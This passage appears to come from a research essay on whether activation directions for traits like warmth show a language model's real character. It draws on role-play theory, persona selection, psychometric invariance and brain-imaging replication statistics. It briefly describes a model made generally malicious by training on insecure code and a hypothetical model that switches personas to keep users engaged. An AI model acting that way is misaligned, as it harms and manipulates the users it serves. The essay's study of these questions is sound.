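The summary view is enough for knowing how a model behaves. Anyone who expects an intervention on one direction to change a trait everywhere is relying on the causal view, and has to test it on several different behaviours.

### An actor who plays cruelty well

A correlate can track a consistent trait in a performance and help to produce it without showing that the performer has the trait. If an actor plays a cruel tyrant every night, some state of the actor's brain presumably tracks the cruelty on stage and helps to produce it, but this doesn't show that the actor is cruel. Most trait directions have the same limitation because they come from replies in which researchers asked for the trait.

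Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a language model has no equivalent of a human actor's off-stage behaviour. They view the model and its sampling procedure as a simulator that can produce an unlimited number of characters but has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own. On their account, "it is role-play all the way down", so when a user provokes a chatbot into making threats, the threats don't reveal its true nature.

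Shanahan and colleagues also prefer to compare a model to an improviser who hasn't settled on a character, because they think the comparison to an actor with a script is misleading. In a game of 20 questions, a person who plays fairly chooses an object at the start, but a model can agree to "think of an object" without choosing one and just give answers that fit its earlier answers. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. They suggest that a model similarly keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far.

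When a user regenerates a reply, the activations for the conversation up to that point are the same each time. A measurement of warmth taken just before the reply can therefore predict the average warmth of the regenerated replies, but not which of them will be warmest. If the replies vary widely in warmth, the measurement describes a range of possible characters rather than a settled one.

Finding directions for traits doesn't refute the role-play view, because Shanahan and colleagues deliberately take no position on whether a model represents its characters internally. A more serious limitation of the view is that they wrote mainly about models before fine-tuning. Post-training could narrow the range of characters so much that one appears in nearly every conversation. They also concede that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot" when the model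 can send emails or otherwise affect the world. A chatbot that plays a cruel character can still harm the person it is talking to.

In Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, post-training has a larger role because it refines a character, the Assistant, that largely explains how the product behaves. They consider it reasonable to attribute beliefs, goals and values to this character, even if it is risky to attribute them to the network. On this view, the ownership premise needs rewording, because a correlate of default warmth would be evidence that the Assistant is warm, not that the network is.

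Their account also suggests how to tell a performance from a trait. Praising a child for bullying teaches the child to be a bully, while praising a child for playing a bully in a school play teaches acting. Similarly, a model trained to write insecure code for users who didn't ask for it can become malicious in general, but this doesn't happen if the same training examples include a request for insecure code. Researchers could train one model each way and measure how active a trait direction is in ordinary conversations. If it became more active in both models, it would be a poor measure of the default character.

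Understanding the Assistant might still not be enough to explain the model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues distinguish a faithful actor, who always plays the character realistically, from an unfaithful one, such as an actor who has Hamlet argue for higher pay for actors. They also describe a mechanism that only selects characters. If a company trained a model to keep users engaged, the model might learn to switch characters whenever a user seemed bored. The model would then be reliably engaging even though none of its characters had that aim, and a search for correlates within any one character would miss the cause.

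One experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences also affect what the model writes in the user's turn. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a user's message saying that a coin flip would decide between two tasks, and let the model complete it. Heads meant a probability problem of a kind the model likes, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It favoured the better task across 50 versions of the experiment, whereas before post-training it usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

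This is evidence that the Assistant's preferences also apply when the Assistant isn't speaking, but it doesn't show that the network has preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, or that the model may have learned to predict stories that go the way the Assistant would like. A similar test for warmth would check whether a model that is warm by default also writes warmer strangers into its stories than its base version does.

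### Two models with the same direction and opposite defaults

Developers could train two chat models from the same base model, one as a cheerful shop assistant with an average warmth reading of 8 and the other as a stern examiner with an average of 2. If the same direction separated warm text from cold text in both models, and steering along it had the same effect, it would pass the tests of decoding, generalisation, specificity and control equally well in both, despite their opposite characters.

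The direction therefore works like a scale for the trait rather than being the trait itself, and the model's usual position on that scale describes its character. Real models are close to this example. The Assistant Axis that Lu and colleagues found in chat models also exists in the base versions, which Marks and colleagues take as evidence that post-training selects a default region in an existing space of characters. Finding a warmth direction in a chat model may show only that its pre-training text contained warm and cold people.

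Comparing average readings is reasonable for two models with the same base, but researchers would have to show separately for each model that higher readings go with replies people consider warmer. Post-training can change the later layers as well, so the same reading could lead to a warm reply in one model and a neutral one in the other.

### Whether human trait names apply to models

Sühr and colleagues dispute an earlier claim, that a test made for people measures the same trait in a model. They compare giving a model such a test to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot was dead.

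Their main requirement is measurement invariance, which means that two individuals with the same level of a trait should have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. A weaker version requires only that the loadings λᵢ in the reflective model be equal across groups. If even the loadings differ, either the test is flawed or the trait is different in the two groups.

In one test, GPT-4 answered a 60-item Big Five questionnaire 100 times. For an item about being inventive, the loading on openness was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in GPT-4. Squaring the loadings shows that openness explains 36% of the variation in people's answers to that item and about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's. If a questionnaire score mostly reflects a habit of choosing a particular option, a direction in the model's activations that predicts the score will track that habit.

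The experiment is weaker evidence against a model having a personality than it may seem, because it treats 100 runs of one model as if they were 100 people. The runs may not differ in openness as people do. If GPT-4 were equally open in every run, openness couldn't explain any of the variation between runs, however well the item measured it. The researchers also had to leave out 18 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer in every run. They acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable, and report that creating variation in other ways, such as with personas, didn't produce invariance either.

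They propose developing traits specifically for AI systems, since some human traits, such as anxiety or trust, may be meaningless for a model. New trait names alone are unlikely to be enough, because Contreras's questionnaire about models' own behaviour still hardly matched human ratings.

### What human personality neuroscience can teach

Neuroscientists usually look for correlates of personality by comparing many people, and this has proved very difficult. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens et al., 2022) used three datasets covering about 50,000 people. In the main analysis of 3,928 children, the median size of the correlation between a brain measure and a psychological one was 0.01, and the largest correlation that replicated was 0.16. With 25 people, about the median for brain-imaging studies, chance alone can shift a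 correlation by 0.52 in either direction. The psychological measures were mainly of cognition and mental health, so these figures may not apply exactly to the Big Five.

The evidence on the Big Five themselves is no more encouraging overall. In *Cortical morphometry of the five-factor model of personality*, Owens, Hyatt and colleagues (2019) reported brain regions associated with each trait in 1,104 people. But in *Nothing to see here*, Chen and Canli (2022) combined the published studies of brain structure and found no replicable results.

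Researchers have since disputed how many people are necessary. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, combined information from across the brain and tested each prediction on people whose data they hadn't used to fit it. For five of six measures, none of them a personality trait, 75 to 500 people were enough. When tested on the same people it was fitted to, the method appeared to predict even randomly shuffled scores, with a correlation of about 0.5. Regressions on a language model's thousands of activation entries carry the same risk.

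Correlations in studies of language models are often far higher than 0.16, but most of these studies compare personas within one model. Suppose that a reading equals b times the level of the trait plus random noise. If s is the standard deviation of the trait and σ that of the noise, the correlation between reading and trait is

r = bs / √(b²s² + σ²)

Suppose an internal reading rises by 1 for each unit of warmth (b = 1), with noise that has a standard deviation of 2 (σ = 2). In a group of models whose natural warmth varies little (standard deviation s = 0.5), the correlation between reading and warmth is 0.24. Prompting one model to be extremely warm and extremely cold might raise s to 4 and the correlation to 0.89, even though the relation between reading and warmth is the same in both cases.

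Choosing extremes is a legitimate way to detect an effect. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, found that selecting mostly young and old people, instead of mostly middle-aged ones, increased the standardised effect of age on grey matter volume by 60%. Marek and colleagues recommend following changes within the same person and using interventions. Studies that prompt or steer one model do both, an advantage over most human research. But the large correlations in these studies don't show how well a reading would distinguish one model's ordinary character from another's.

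Kang and colleagues also warn against assuming that effects within individuals and between individuals are the same. A model's warmth reading might rise whenever its replies become warmer, even though models with higher average readings are no warmer than the rest. This could happen if some models have longer activation vectors. A study with several personas for each of several models should therefore estimate the two effects separately.

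### What a study across many models would need

Separately trained models don't share activation coordinates, so the 500th entry of an activation can relate to warmth in one model and to punctuation in another. This can happen even when the models behave identically. If a researcher swaps two entries in every activation of a model and rearranges its parameters to match, its outputs stay the same. But if the activations had only two entries, a warmth direction of (3, 0) would become (0, 3), and the cosine similarity between the two is zero. Many models also have activations of different lengths, which rules out a direct comparison.

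Comparing tables of relations among traits avoids this problem, but doesn't show how warm a model is. To compare levels, researchers could find a separate direction in each model and place its ordinary replies between two extremes, as PVNI does. The extremes would come from the same human-rated texts for every model, so the result wouldn't depend on how well a model plays a role. Suppose one model's average reading is 2 for the cold texts, 10 for the warm ones and 8 for its own ordinary replies, which puts its replies 75% of the way from cold to warm. Another model with readings of −1, 3 and 0 would be at 25%. This calibration assumes that a reading means the same thing whether the model is processing a text or writing one. Human ratings of the replies would have to confirm that.

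The study would also need enough models. Jajcay, Tomeček and colleagues (2026), in *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics*, give a standard formula for the sample size:

N = ((Z_α + Z_β) / C)² + 3

C is ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), where r is the expected correlation. For an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at the usual 5% significance level, Z_α is 1.96 and Z_β is 0.84. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 then requires 85 independent models, and detecting one of 0.16 requires about 300.

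Few language models are independent of one another. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many of which developers made from a small number of pre-trained ones. If a study has 100 models in ten families of ten, and 80% of the variation in warmth is between families, it has about as much information as a study of roughly 12 independent models (100 / (1 + 9 × 0.8)). Sühr and colleagues also ask what a representative sample of language models would be, which is still unsettled.

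More conversations per model can't fully replace more models. Extra conversations make each model's average reading more precise, but they don't show whether the pattern holds in other models. *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies* (Ooi, Orban et al., 2025) reports a similar limit in predicting people's cognitive scores from brain scans. With 200 people and 14 minutes of scanning each, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.33. Scanning 3.5 times as many people raised it to 0.45, while scanning each person 4.1 times as long raised it only to 0.40.

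### What a failed search would show

Jajcay and colleagues tried to replicate nine links between personality and brain connectivity from an earlier study of 71 people. With 84 people, they had a 75% to 95% chance of detecting effects of the reported size, but they confirmed none. The earlier study's lenient significance threshold, 1 in 90 for each test, should produce about ten false positives. At the same threshold, the new data also gave about ten positive results, but for different links. If researchers tested each of the roughly 459,000 feed-forward neurons in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 at this threshold, about 5,100 would pass by chance.

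The researchers stress that their result doesn't disprove a link between personality and the brain. A failed search in a language model would also have several explanations. For example, the information might be spread over many units. Suppose 1,000 neurons each correlate with warmth at only 0.05 and their noise is independent. None would look important alone, but their average would correlate with warmth at about 0.85. Marek and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind in the brain, where the best single connection correlated with a measure of acquired knowledge at 0.16 and a combination of many connections at 0.39.

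The code might also be non-linear. Imagine that activations have two entries, and that a reply is warm when both have the same sign:

| Reply | Activations |
|---|---|
| Warm | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) |
| Cold | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) |

The average activation is (0, 0) for both warm and cold replies, so subtracting one average from the other gives no difference. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four activations correctly. Multiplying the two entries gives 1 for every warm reply and −1 for every cold one, so the activations do contain information about warmth, and a later layer could use it.

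A failure to find a direction for a model's warmth may have a more ordinary explanation, such as a noisy behavioural index, the wrong layer or too few examples. To narrow these down, researchers could run the same search for a property with a known direction, or train a copy of the model to be slightly warmer and check whether the method detects the change. If the method passes these tests but still finds no direction for the model's default warmth, a compact linear code as strong as the ones it detected becomes less likely.

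Such a result would be evidence against a single inner cause of the model's warmth, especially if interventions also changed reassurance, help and compromise separately. But it wouldn't show that a reliably warm model lacks warmth. If people consistently rate its ordinary replies as warm, something in its computation must produce them, whether or not researchers can find it. Someone who regards a trait as a summary of behaviour would have no reason to stop calling the model warm.
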